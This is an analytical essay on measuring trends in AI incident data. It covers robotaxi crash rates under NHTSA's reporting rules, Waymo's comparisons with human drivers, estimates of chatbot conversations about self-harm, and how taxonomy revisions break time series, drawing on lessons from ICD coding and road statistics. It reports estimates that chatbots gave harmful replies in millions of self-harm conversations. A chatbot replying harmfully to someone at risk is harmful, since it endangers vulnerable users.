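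The framework is also hard to apply to deliberate harm, because attackers don't publish how often they try. US complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of adults online was roughly stable, so complaints per online adult rose by about half. But if fraudsters using deepfakes made three times as many attempts, the success rate per attempt may have fallen. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly rate deepfake investment scams as unclassifiable.

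### Automated vehicles in 2024 and 2025

They are most confident in their finding about automated vehicle incidents in NHTSA's mandatory reports. Incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles. The counts are first-tier evidence, while the mileage estimates, which draw on several partial sources, are second-tier.

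Mengesha and colleagues report 5.4 for 2025, presumably because they used unrounded mileage. Exposure rose by a factor of 3.3 and the rate fell by about 42%, so the classification is "mitigating", with a probability of 91%. The probabilities of "unclassifiable" and "escalating" are 6.9% and 2.1%. These figures assume an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for the counts and 1.5 for the mileage.

#### Extrapolated mileage

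Mengesha and colleagues based their 2025 mileage estimate on an industry association's total. ITS Digest's *AV Industry Passes 145 Million Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that this total covers robotaxis, empty vehicles and long-haul trucks, so it mixes city streets with highways. To extend the estimate to the end of the year, they scaled up Waymo's announced milestones, which imply about 170 million miles by December, using Waymo's share of the industry.

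They had two estimates of that share and used the average. The first, 49%, is Waymo's share of the association's miles. The second, 68%, is Waymo's share of the crash reports, which would match its share of the miles only if every company had the same crash rate. Using each estimate alone gives a wide range:

| Waymo's assumed share of all miles | Industry miles in 2025 | Incidents per million miles |
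|---|---|---|
| 49% | about 234 million | 4.4 |
| Average, as published | about 187 million | 5.5 |
| 68% | about 137 million | 7.5 |

Even the highest rate is below the 9.4 for 2024. Two rough checks suggest about 6. Mileage data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) put Waymo's driverless miles at about 39 million in 2024, or 69% of the estimated industry total. If Waymo had the same share in 2025, the industry drove about 170 million miles that year. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* cites a 2026 report of 360 million miles in total. If that count ran to May 2026, steady growth since May 2025 would also imply about 170 million miles for 2025.

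#### Several reports for one crash

The counts are less certain than a factor of 1.1 suggests. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety cleaned the federal data on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, or 1.73 records per incident. Some duplicates were updates, and others came from two companies reporting the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did for Cruise's crashes.

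Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't describe removing duplicates. In the worst case, the 537 incidents for 2024 would contain duplicates at the average rate and the 1,021 for 2025 would contain none. The true count for 2024 would then be about 310, the incident rate would be 5.4, and the improvement would disappear. That is unlikely, because Cruise had suspended its driverless service in October 2023 and the old reporting rules still applied for almost half of 2025. But even a smaller drop in duplication would exaggerate the fall in the incident rate.

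NHTSA publishes a field that links reports of the same incident, so analysts can merge most duplicates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the field may be missing or wrong when a report lacks other details, such as the vehicle's identification number.

#### The change in reporting rules

The federal requirement to report these crashes comes from a document called the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The most recent amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, in the middle of the second period. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the criteria in the last column:

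| Crash with an automated driving system engaged | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, tow-away, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report within five days |
| Other crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | Report the following month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report | Report the following month |
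| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | Report | No report |

Under the amendment, one report per crash is also normally enough when several companies are responsible for the vehicle, unless they have different information. Both changes reduce the number of reports without making any vehicle safer.

By the mileage estimates above, automated vehicles drove about 130 million miles in 2025 after the amendment. At the 2024 rate, those miles would have produced about 1,225 incidents, and the full year's miles about 1,760, which is 740 more than the recorded number. To explain the whole fall, the new rules would have had to eliminate about 60% of the 1,225 reports expected after the amendment.

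The fall seems too large for the damage threshold alone to explain. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Many of these may involve little damage, but only the ones in which someone else hit the Waymo could be exempt. The threshold, fewer duplicates and an overestimate of mileage could together explain much more of the fall.

For these reasons, 91% is too high. Raising the uncertainty factor for the counts from 1.1 to 1.5 would lower the probability of "mitigating" to about 75%. That calculation still treats errors in both directions as equally likely, but the known changes in reporting would mostly make 2025 look better than it was. The rate probably fell, but by less than 42%.

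A more reliable trend would use only the crashes in the table's first row, because operators had to report them both before and after the amendment. Hanki's collision would be included because she was a cyclist. The counts would be smaller and more variable, but a threshold for minor damage couldn't affect them.

Official mileage data would also help, but NHTSA doesn't plan to collect it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argues that adding mileage would change the order's focus and burden. In the same notice, NHTSA gives the need to compare trends as one reason for keeping the rule that covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the automation was last engaged.

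### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The rate of 5.5 incidents per million miles is not comparable with police statistics for human drivers, because robotaxi operators have to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. In the federal data, Teoh and colleagues found reports of vehicles that had run over small debris or been struck by the arm of a parking gate. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, which weren't crashes, weren't on public roads, or happened while a person was driving.

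They then read the operators' accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and, ignoring expensive sensors and company logos, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met or possibly met this standard. The share was 33% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, so a count of reports would exaggerate the difference from human driving more in some cities than in others.

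Waymo was the only operator with suitable mileage data. By this standard, its driverless vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind. The judgements depend on the companies' own accounts, so some crashes that seemed minor may have been worse.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, concentrated instead on outcomes that are easier to identify in both kinds of data, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Their study for Waymo, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles, also found significantly lower crash rates than for human drivers. Like Cryer and Langley's severity threshold for hospital injuries, this focus reduces reporting bias but leaves fewer events to analyse.

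Waymo now publishes results for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, for its three largest markets and for all five.

| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| All five markets | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The human benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without it, the overall benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. However, the correction is national, and reporting may vary between cities.

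Location makes a larger difference. A robotaxi company with two injury crashes per million miles would have a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix but a 70% lower rate than those in San Francisco. A benchmark has to cover the same mix of places as the vehicles it is compared with. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons of all police-reported crashes, partly because California's police data leave out many crashes that cause only property damage.

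None of these results establishes that automated vehicles in general are safer than human drivers. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their rates.

### Millions of conversations about self-harm

For chatbots and self-harm, the AIID had two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues instead built their main estimate from platform data:

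| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Their verdict is again "mitigating", because the harmful share fell while exposure grew. Harmful conversations still increased by about 1.6 million.

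The estimate has four main inputs:

1. They worked out the number of weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's worldwide users, the US share of them and ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The result rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly users who, according to OpenAI in October 2025, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
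3. They added up the weeks, counting one conversation per affected user per week.
4. They applied the share of undesired replies that OpenAI's models gave in difficult test conversations. This was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

OpenAI's figures therefore stand in for those of every chatbot in the country. The 0.15% comes from a single month, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in users. If a larger share of users began to confide in chatbots, exposure more than tripled. The 60% figure is also for one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. There are no comparable figures for the models people used at the start of that year.

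The test conversations were deliberately challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

#### Where the improvement comes from

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies. When they then divided harm by exposure to get a rate, most of the errors in user numbers canceled out. The fall in the rate almost entirely reflects the improvement OpenAI reported in its own models.

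ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so this improvement may not apply to a large part of the market. Suppose that other services handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and continued to give harmful replies 60% of the time. The overall harmful share would then be

$$0.65 \times 33\% + 0.35 \times 60\% \approx 43\%$$

That is still lower than in 2024, but there would be about 5.1 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million.

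Annual totals also don't show when the change happened. Rebuilding the monthly figures from the same inputs gives about 650,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and 130,000 in December. The harmful share was flat for 19 months and then fell sharply, and by December even the absolute number was well below its peak. The framework can't show this decline because it compares only the two yearly totals. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a reversal within a period.

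#### What the 58.6% means

The published probabilities are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Under the method's own assumptions, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is over 80%, so the 58.6% figure does not measure that chance.

The harm estimates have an uncertainty factor of 2 and the exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. The best estimate of the change is

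$$\Delta = \ln\frac{4/2.4}{12/4} \approx -0.59$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.58. This gives a probability of about 82% that the rate fell by more than the 5% margin, and 14% that it rose by more than that. The framework then subtracts one from the other and treats only the difference, about 69%, as classifiable. It divides this 69% in the ratio 82 to 14, which gives roughly 59% for mitigating and 10% for escalating. The remaining 31% becomes unclassifiable.

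The subtraction is a cautious way to avoid a conclusion when the direction is unclear, but it makes the results hard to interpret. An analyst should publish the 82% as well. Both numbers depend on uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. The calculation also draws harm and exposure independently, although one was derived from the other.

The verdict depends on what we assume about other chatbots. If their replies didn't improve, as in the example above, the same method would give about 32% for mitigating and 56% for unclassifiable.

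### When reporting bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a stable bias affects both periods equally. If *p* is the reporting probability, then

$$\frac{\text{recorded}_2}{\text{recorded}_1} = \frac{p_2}{p_1} \times \frac{\text{true}_2}{\text{true}_1}$$

When *p* is the same in both periods, it cancels out of the comparison. A database that records only 1% of harms will still show a doubling when harm doubles, apart from chance variation. This is a good argument for the test data on chatbots. If the difficult conversations inflate the rate of harmful replies by the same factor for every model, the 60% and the 33% are both too high, but the relative improvement is correct.

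In incident databases, *p*, the share of incidents that get recorded, rarely stays constant. AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm rose sixfold while exposure tripled, so the recorded rate doubled. That trend would count as "escalating" if *p* had stayed constant. If *p* also doubled, the true rate was flat, and several lawsuits and heavy press coverage could easily have doubled it. The platform data suggest that the true rate fell enough that *p* would have more than tripled.

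Removing safety tests and composite stories leaves two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. Exposure also tripled, so the rate looks flat. But with so few cases, the 95% range for the change in the rate, allowing only for chance, runs from a fall of about 80% to a tenfold rise.

The overall *p* can also change even when every group's reporting stays the same, as with car occupants and cyclists in Umeå. Calculating a separate trend for each kind of harm helps if each kind has enough cases.

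False entries also distort trends, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it. Suppose a database records 10% of real harms and gains 50 irrelevant entries each year. If real harms double from 100 to 200 a year, the yearly count rises from 60 to 70, an increase of only 17%. If the number of irrelevant entries rises with the volume of AI news, the count can rise even when real harm doesn't.

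Compulsory reporting doesn't guarantee a constant *p* either. For driver assistance systems in privately owned cars, NHTSA notes that some manufacturers learn about a crash automatically from the car, while others may depend on the owner to tell them. A manufacturer that improves its cars' data links will report more crashes, even if the cars are no more dangerous than before.

Before relying on the argument, an analyst should calculate how much *p* would have to change to overturn the result, then look for anything that could have changed it by that much. For automated vehicles, a 42% fall in reporting would produce the whole apparent improvement, and the June 2025 amendment is an obvious possible cause of part of such a fall. Database maintainers can make this check easier by logging changes to their sources, rules and software, and by running the old and new methods side by side for a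 few months.

### "AI incidents are rising"

In a November 2025 article, *AI Incidents Are Rising*, Caroline Jeanmaire and S. Boger of The Future Society, a policy organisation, urged the United States to prepare plans for AI failures. Counts in the public databases have risen. A chart by Mengesha and colleagues shows the increase in monthly counts of incidents and hazards in the OECD's AIM.

Rising counts show that journalists are publishing more stories that meet the databases' definitions. Without duplicates and composite stories, the counts also give a rough minimum for the number of harms people have alleged. They may be a reasonable basis for planning responses, because an agency's workload depends on how many incidents reach it, whatever the rate per user.

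The counts alone can't establish that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use or that total harm is growing. It is plausible that total harm is growing, because so many more people use AI, and the estimates for chatbots and automated vehicles both suggest that it is. But those estimates needed data on exposure, and they also suggest that risk per use fell.

Robotaxi crash counts are likely to be misunderstood in the same way. For its paperwork estimates, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year over the next three years, more than five times the 1,021 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted for 2025. If mileage grows by the same factor, the crash rate will not change.

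## Revising the categories without breaking the time series

A trend can also change because someone has revised the categories. AI taxonomies have to change as AI does, but every revision can abruptly raise or lower a count, and readers may mistake this for a change in the incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues list this conflict between updating categories and keeping counts comparable among their open problems. Health agencies have faced it for over a century, and the United States has used ten revisions of the ICD since 1900.

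### A coding rule in Norway

Until 2005, a local rule told Norwegian coders to record a death from an unexplained broken thigh bone as a fall. The registry then adopted the World Health Organization's rule, which assigns these deaths to X59, the code for an unspecified factor. Ellingsen, Alfsen and colleagues (2022), in *Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019*, give the number of X59 deaths before and after:

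| Years | What coders did | X59 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | Followed the local rule | 95 on average |
| 2005–2014 | Followed the international rule | 644 on average |
| 2015 and 2016 | Followed the same rule during a quality project | 264 and 232 |
| 2017–2019 | Followed the same rule after the project | 540 on average |

The number of deaths coded to X59 rose nearly sevenfold, fell by more than half and then more than doubled, but none of these swings shows a change in how people died.

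The new rule also lowered the official count of falls, which was about 420 a year in the following decade. Under the old rule, it could have been as high as 930 a year, because most X59 deaths involved a hip or thigh injury.

Drug deaths had a similar break in 2003, when the WHO changed another rule. Coders had been recording an accidental overdose by someone with an addiction as a substance use disorder, but now had to record it as an accidental poisoning. Recorded poisonings in the main category for narcotics rose from an average of 16 a year to 165.

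Both changes made Norway's data look worse because the Global Burden of Disease study treats X59 and most of the poisoning codes as garbage codes. The share of garbage codes went up partly because the registry was following the international rules more closely.

Other changes in the same data probably reflect better information. Among deaths from strokes and related diseases, the share coded as "unspecified stroke" fell from about 60% to 41%, and Ellingsen and colleagues think wider use of diagnostic tests explains much of this. An analyst who has only the annual counts can't tell this kind of change from the effect of a new rule, so a registry needs to publish a dated list of its rule changes.

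### Coding the same records twice

The standard remedy is to code one set of records under both versions. The events are the same, so any difference in the counts must come from the coding. The comparability ratio expresses this difference:

$$C = \frac{\text{count under the new version}}{\text{count under the old version}}$$

The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths in 1999. For *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001), the National Center for Health Statistics used ICD-10 to recode 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total, that already had ICD-9 codes. The researchers first had to match the table rows. The old table had one row for accidents and adverse effects of medical care, while the new one separated them, so a simple comparison would have combined the effects of the new coding and the new layout.

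ICD-9 classified 6,152 of these deaths as falls and ICD-10 classified 5,173, a ratio of 0.841. As in Norway, the ICD-10 count is lower because ICD-9 classified unexplained fractures as falls, while ICD-10 assigns them to X59.

To compare years on either side of the switch, an analyst multiplies the old count by the ratio. Suppose a state recorded 1,000 fatal falls in 1998 and 900 in 1999, an apparent drop of 10%. Under ICD-10, the 1998 figure would have been about 841, so deaths from falls rose by 7%. In real data, recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia dropped by 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. The ratio of 0.698 lowers the 1998 figure to 64,144, which leaves a drop of only 0.7%.

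The next table gives the ratios for injuries. The final ones come from CDC's *Comparability ratio*, which doesn't list all the categories.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 count | ICD-10 count | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unintentional injuries | 30,163 | 31,084 | 1.031 | 1.025 |
| All transport accidents | 17,586 | 17,547 | 0.998 | – |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 17,051 | 14,539 | 0.853 | 0.953 |
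| Falls | 6,152 | 5,173 | 0.841 | – |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.996 | 1.002 |
| Homicide | 12,308 | 12,287 | 0.998 | 1.002 |

The broad categories hardly changed, even though ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories to ICD-9's 5,000 and grouped transport accidents by the injured person instead of the vehicle. Most of the disruption was one level down, in categories such as falls and motor vehicle accidents.

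The motor vehicle ratio also shows why an agency should dual-code records before it publishes anything under the new version. Under ICD-10, coders had to assign a death to "other land transport accidents" unless the certificate made clear that a *motor* vehicle was involved. After seeing the 15% drop, US officials decided that coders could assume a motor vehicle was involved if the crash happened on a road. They applied this rule starting with the first national figures for 1999, which raised the ratio to 0.975. Dual coding also exposed errors in the coding software, which had put some deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis in the wrong categories.

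The final ratio for motor vehicles was lower, at 0.953, so the remaining effect was nearly twice as large as in the preliminary study. That study left out most of the certificates the software had rejected, including some for injuries, which may explain the difference. A dual-coded sample needs to include the records that are hard to code.

### How precise the ratio is

Let *a* be the number of records that both versions put in a category, *b* the number that only the old version puts there, and *c* the number that only the new one does. Then

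$$C = \frac{a+c}{a+b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{a(1-C)^2 + bC^2 + c}}{a+b}$$

Suppose a team codes the same 300 AI incidents under two versions of a taxonomy. Both versions classify 45 incidents as physical injuries, the old one adds another 15, and the new one adds another 3. The ratio of the new count to the old is 48/60 = 0.80, with a standard error of 0.063 and a 95% range of about 0.68 to 0.92. The new version lowers the injury count, but the reduction could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%.

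Using the same records for both counts removes most of the chance variation. For falls, the American study's standard error was 0.0049, but it would have been about 0.016 if the researchers had compared two separate groups of deaths with the same counts. The researchers generally didn't publish a ratio if either count was below 20. Syphilis just qualified, with 33 deaths under ICD-9 and 21 under ICD-10, and the 95% range for its ratio ran from 0.40 to 0.87.

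### What the ratio can't correct

A revision can move equal numbers of records into and out of a category and still produce a ratio of 1. The ratio also doesn't show which version is more accurate. If most unexplained fractures in the United States come from falls, as they do in Norway, the ICD-9 count of falls was more accurate. In that case, raising the newer figures would give a better estimate of fatal falls than lowering the older ones.

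Ratios can also go out of date quickly. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55, mainly because ICD-10 added deaths that had been coded under ICD-9 as presenile dementia. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded under ICD-9 as Alzheimer's rose by 6%, but those coded as presenile dementia rose by 32%. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the ratio had reached at least 1.69 by 1998 and could be 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. The mix of AI incidents changes faster than the mix of dementia diagnoses. A ratio based on incidents from 2023, when few people used AI agents, would be a poor guide to a revision in 2026.

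The CDC also warns that its ratios may not suit figures for a particular age, race or sex. The ratio for falls is presumably lower among old people, who have most of the hip fractures, than among young people. Similarly, a ratio for all physical injuries in AI incidents might be badly wrong for injuries involving chatbots.

### Serious road injuries in Great Britain

British police forces changed how they record severity, and nobody could recode the old records. Officers used to judge whether a casualty's injuries were slight or serious, using an agreed definition. In the newer systems, they choose injuries from a list and the software sets the severity from the worst one. For example, it classes a broken arm as serious and a sprain as slight. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* reports that two of these systems appeared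 to add 5% to 15% to the national total of serious injuries.

An old record that contains only the officer's verdict of "slight" can't be converted, because the software needs to know what the injury was. The Office for National Statistics therefore developed a statistical adjustment. Surrey's police had switched in 2012, about half of the English forces followed in late 2015 or early 2016, and Scotland switched in 2019, so there were always some forces to compare with others. The method has three main steps:

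1. Fit a logistic regression for the probability that a casualty is recorded as serious, given the recording system and other details. The Department for Transport explains that the model allows this probability to follow a different trend in each police force.
2. Use the model to give each non-fatal casualty a probability of being serious if every force had used the newer kind of system. Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* provides these probabilities for casualties since 2004.
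3. Add up the probabilities. Ten casualties with a probability of 30% each count as three serious injuries.

The different dates help separate the effect of the software from real changes in road safety. If cars became safer everywhere in 2016, serious injuries should have fallen across all forces, including those that hadn't switched. But a local change could still distort the model's estimate of the software's effect if, for example, a force retrained its officers in the same month it switched.

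A single national ratio would have been wrong for many forces. Recorded serious injuries rose markedly in London after the switch but stayed fairly stable in Durham, where the police already checked each casualty's severity against the injury. In Gloucestershire, the adjustment lowers some older figures, possibly because officers there had been recording more casualties as serious than other forces did.

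The adjusted history also changes when the department reruns the model with new data. Adding the 2020 data changed the national annual trends by less than 0.5%, but it changed the figures for forces that had switched in 2019 by 2% to 8%. Northamptonshire's police adopted a different injury-based system in January 2024, and including their data had a large effect that the department doesn't yet understand. For the 2024 statistics, the department treated Northamptonshire as if the force hadn't switched.

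The department recommends adjusted figures for any comparison that mixes the two kinds of recording. According to Mark Pont, writing for the statistics regulator, the department will publish both the adjusted and unadjusted series at least until every force has switched. This is sensible because it lets users see how much of a trend comes from the adjustment model.

Dual coding is the better method when the original information survives. It directly measures how the new rules change the coding of each record, whereas the British model estimates this from differences between forces. An AI database with one editorial team usually switches to new rules all at once, so it would have no comparison group.

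### Versions of the CSET taxonomy

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has labels from two versions of the CSET taxonomy. *CSETv0* covers the earlier version, but its introduction calls it "the second edition". The introduction to version 1 uses the same wording, so a reader could easily mix up the two.

Some fields are easy to connect across the two versions. Version 0 rates a system's autonomy as high, medium or low. Version 1 uses very similar definitions but numbers the levels 1, 2 and 3, with 1 the most autonomous. Version 1 also splits version 0's single sector for public administration and defence into two, which an analyst can add back together.

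Severity is much harder to convert. In version 0, an incident is "severe" if it killed or gravely injured a few people, or almost did. Version 1 instead records whether there was an AI harm, meaning that an entity experienced a harm event or issue directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. No formula can turn one into the other, so someone would have to code a set of incidents under both versions, and version 0 covers only about 100 incidents.

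The charts for version 1 allow a similar comparison, though, because the AI Incident Database counts the same incidents with and without CSET's definition of AI harm. Dividing one count by the other gives the effect of adopting the narrower definition:

| Sector | All coded incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 0.72 |
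| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 0.54 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 0.88 |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| All sector entries | 268 | 174 | 0.65 |

If the AIID adopted this definition for new incidents only, its count would drop by about a third. Incidents would appear to fall by 60% in education and 12% in law enforcement, and people would probably attribute those drops to changes in schools and police departments. Only the first two sectors meet the American minimum of 20 incidents in both columns, so the other ratios are rough.

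The MIT taxonomy has changed too. Sidhu and colleagues describe 24 narrower domains, while the AIID's labels use a version with 23. If a new domain covers incidents that were previously coded under older ones, the older domains' counts will fall even if nothing else changes.

### New software and new models

When software does the coding, changing the software can break a time series even if the categories stay the same. The OECD's AI incident monitor, AIM, has used its current sequence of language models since November 2024. A chart that spans that month compares counts produced by two methods, unless the OECD has run the older news through the current models.

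To measure such a break, the OECD would have to run the old and new software on the same raw news, including articles that either version discards. Coding AIM's saved records twice wouldn't be enough, because a new filter also changes which news stories become records.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a less visible risk. In April 2025, Mylius wrote that it used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. With that setup, the model that codes the incidents can change whenever Anthropic releases a new version. Suppose one version finds 80% of the physical injuries in the reports and the next finds 95%. If both make equally few false identifications, recorded injuries will rise by about 19% in the month of the switch.

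The tracker's model first summarises the incident and identifies the harms, then rates their severity in a separate request, using only the structured information from the first step. A new instruction for identifying harms could therefore also alter the severity ratings, even if the severity scale stays the same. Recording a version number for the scale alone wouldn't show that the instruction had changed.

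### Recoding the whole archive

One reason Mylius gives for using a language model is that it can apply new taxonomies to old records. Recoding the AIID's 1,460 incidents would take 2,920 requests, at two per incident, while human coders would need weeks. If the new codes cover every year, the time series has no break at the date of the revision, and no ratio based on a sample is needed.

Recoding the original reports under the newest version also avoids the error that builds up when versions are linked by a chain of ratios. Suppose a database revises its categories every year and connects each version to the next with a ratio that has a standard error of 5%. After three revisions, the combined standard error is about 9% if the errors are independent.

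Recoding is only possible if the database has kept those reports. Even among the American death records, 21,290 of 2,318,212 lack ICD-10 codes, according to Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*. The agency had lost the original input files for some of these. For others, it had corrected the final cause of death but not the input file, so recoding would have restored the error. The preliminary study excluded about 40,000 records for this second reason, and nearly all of them were injury deaths, particularly suicides and homicides.

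AI databases could easily have both problems. News sites delete or rewrite articles, so a link doesn't preserve the source text. A database editor might also change an incident's cause after a court ruling without adding the ruling to the file, and the next model would then code the incident from the outdated news story. A short summary can't replace the source text, because it may leave out the details needed to apply a new category.

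The new series also needs checking against human codes, with a separate sample for each period. If a model finds 90% of the injuries in recent incidents but only 75% in older ones with less detailed reports, injuries will seem to have risen by 20% when they were flat. The model may also use information that isn't in the reports. For example, a 2026 model's training data could include the outcome of a 2023 lawsuit, but not that of a case from last month. Coders should therefore compare the model's reasons with the source text. Mylius's tool makes this easier by storing a short justification for each decision.

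### A procedure for revisions

An AI incident database could revise its taxonomy like this:

1. **Keep the top level stable.** Use a few broad categories, such as physical injury and financial loss, and make most changes below them. Create each new category inside a single broad one, so that analysts can still add up the old total.
2. **Date every version.** Store the version of the categories, coding manual, instructions and exact model with each code. Add new codes beside the old ones instead of overwriting them.
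3. **Revise on fixed dates.** Once a year is probably often enough for the main categories. If a new kind of incident appears in between, give it a provisional tag within its existing category.
4. **Code an overlap sample.** Before the switch, code recent incidents under both versions, including the hard cases and some items that the software filtered out. Read the records that change category, and fix any rule that moves them by mistake.
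5. **Publish the ratios.** Give the full table of old codes against new ones, with standard errors, and continue both series for at least a year.
6. **Mark a break where no bridge exists.** Leave a gap in the chart and don't calculate growth across it.

The overlap sample may need to be large. If a tenth of the incidents leave a category and none enter it, estimating the ratio with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 36 incidents from the old category. If that category makes up 5% of the database, a random sample would need about 720 incidents, or roughly half of the AIID. Human coders should therefore take extra records from the rare categories and weight the results, as in an audit. If a language model does the coding, it is simpler to code everything twice.

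Stable broad categories can also become a problem if they no longer fit the harms that people report. Maintainers should then change them, but less often than the detailed categories, and recode the whole archive each time. If the sources for the earliest years are gone, maintainers should start the new series in the first year with complete sources and keep the old series available under its own version number.

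## Comparing countries, legal regimes and databases

Comparing two countries that use different definitions is like comparing records from before and after a database changed its categories, except that both sets of definitions stay in use. Road agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. They have mostly solved it for deaths and partly solved it for serious injuries, but they still disagree about how many people some countries' police records miss.

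### Deaths within 30 days

Anyone counting road deaths has to decide how long after a crash a death still counts. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body that collects road statistics, uses a limit of 30 days and leaves out suicides. The European Union uses the same limit. France used a six-day limit until it switched to 30 days in 2005.

For countries whose police stop counting sooner, statisticians multiply the official count by a conversion factor. The standard factors come from the share of 30-day deaths that usually happen within each shorter period:

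| Police count deaths within | Share of 30-day deaths | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 77% | 1.30 |
| 3 days | 87% | 1.15 |
| 7 days | 92% | 1.08 |
| 30 days | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 103% | 0.97 |

A country that records 1,000 deaths within 24 hours would therefore report 1,300. The factor assumes that the same share of deaths occurs within 24 hours everywhere. If better ambulances keep more casualties alive past the first day, so that only 70% of the deaths happen by then, the right figure is about 1,430. A factor based on a country's own follow-up of casualties is better than the standard one, and it needs updating as trauma care changes.

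### Serious injuries

Countries used to define serious injuries differently. Germany, for example, counts people who spend at least 24 hours in hospital, so its figure depends partly on how readily doctors admit patients. In 2013, EU countries agreed on a clinical threshold called MAIS3+, which covers casualties whose worst injury scores at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. This usually includes a broken femur but not a broken wrist.

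The European Commission lets countries reach this number in three ways:

1. Count the patients in hospital data, after converting their ICD codes to severity scores.
2. Link police records to hospital records, and take the severity from the hospital.
3. Apply a correction factor to the police count.

These methods have different weaknesses. Hospital data miss road casualties whose records have no external cause code. Linkage misses people whose names or dates don't match across records. The accuracy of a correction factor depends on the sample used to calculate it, and an old sample may not reflect a rise in cycling injuries that the police rarely hear about. Software for converting ICD codes to severity scores also varies, so two countries can apply the same threshold to identical injuries and publish different totals. Each country's method should therefore appear next to its figure.

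### Road deaths in China and India

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its own estimates of road deaths because many official counts are incomplete. Its 2023 global status report on road safety, which covers 2021, differs greatly from the official figures for the two most populous countries:

| 2021 | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Official count | about 62,000 | about 154,000 |
| WHO estimate | about 248,000 | about 217,000 |
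| Official count as a share of the estimate | 25% | 71% |
| Official deaths per 100,000 people | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| Estimated deaths per 100,000 people | 17.4 | 15.4 |

China's road death rate is less than half of India's in the official counts, but slightly higher than India's in the WHO's estimates. The 30-day rule explains very little of this difference. Chinese police count deaths within seven days, and adjusting to 30 days with the factor of 1.08 would add only about 5,000 deaths to a count that is 186,000 below the WHO's estimate.

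The WHO's method for estimating road deaths depends on how well a country registers deaths. Where registration is nearly complete, the WHO starts from death certificates and reassigns some of the vaguely coded ones. For most countries without such data, it uses a regression based on factors such as income, the number of vehicles and access to health care.

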